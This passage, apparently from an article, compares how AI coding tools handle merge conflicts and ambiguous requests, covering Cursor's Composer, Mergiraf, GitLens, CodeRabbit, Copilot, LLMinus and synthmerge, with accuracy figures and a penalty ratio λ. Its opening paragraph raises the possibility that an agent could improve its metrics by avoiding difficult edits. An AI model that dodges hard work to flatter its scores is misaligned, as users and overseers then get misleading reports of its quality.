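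Cursor hasn't published the reward before or after the change, or said how many of the questions were justified. Some surely were, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. Cursor also hasn't reported whether wrong edits increased once Composer started editing more again. In a separate comparison of versions, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These figures can't establish whether wrong edits increased, because an agent that avoids difficult edits could improve both.

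### Merge tools that leave conflicts in place

Several merge tools now in use can abstain. Mergiraf, the rule-based tool from the replay studies, keeps the conflict markers in cases that look suspicious. For example, if two developers each add a different instruction at the end of the same loop, it leaves the conflict because the order may matter. It also sometimes abstains where Git would not. When both branches add the same key to a settings file in different places, Mergiraf reports a conflict, while Git can merge them without a warning and leave the key in the file twice.

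GitKraken's *GitLens 18.2* describes a tool that uses a language model to propose a resolution for every conflicting file. If the model isn't confident enough about a file, the tool marks it "Needs Review" and leaves it in conflict. Users review the other proposals, and the tool writes nothing to their files until they apply them. A user who spots an error at this stage loses only the time spent reading it, so λ is probably lower than for a tool that commits its merges directly.

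CodeRabbit, a code review service, commits its merge conflict resolutions directly. According to *Introducing Resolve Merge Conflicts* (Sopala, 2026), the service's agent declines if the conflict involves security-critical code, such as login checks or encryption, or if the two sides made contradictory design decisions. The first rule amounts to a higher λ for code where mistakes do more harm. If the agent declines one file, it abandons the whole merge, leaving the developer to resolve every conflicting file, and names the declined file and the reason in a comment. Sopala calls the bar for declining "intentionally high" but doesn't report how often the agent declines or how often its merges are wrong.

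Other tools seem to attempt every conflict. GitHub's *Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button that has Copilot resolve the conflicts, check that the build and tests still pass, and upload the result. It mentions no case in which Copilot would leave a conflict unresolved. By default, GitHub adds Copilot's changes to the pull request's branch and then asks the user to review them. *LLMinus* (Levin, 2026) presents an experimental tool for the Linux kernel that gives a model similar past conflicts and builds the merged code. It also states no rule for abstaining.

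The open-source tool synthmerge queries several models for a resolution and places their answers inside the existing conflict markers, so the conflict stays open until a person chooses. It is the only one of these language-model tools that comes with accuracy figures. On 1,129 conflicts in C, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the developers' text, apart from spacing, 63% of the time. A model trained for merging matched it 71% of the time and failed to answer only six times. If every answer that didn't match was wrong, the trained model would break even at a penalty ratio (λ) of 2.5, so it would be worth using at λ = 2 even without abstaining.

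That is better than any model's result on the Java conflicts in *Merge-Bench*, but these conflicts may have been easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 53% across all languages in *Merge-Bench*, where C was one of the harder languages. synthmerge also shows when several models agree on a resolution. This agreement could serve as a confidence score, but synthmerge's developers haven't published how much more often those resolutions are correct.
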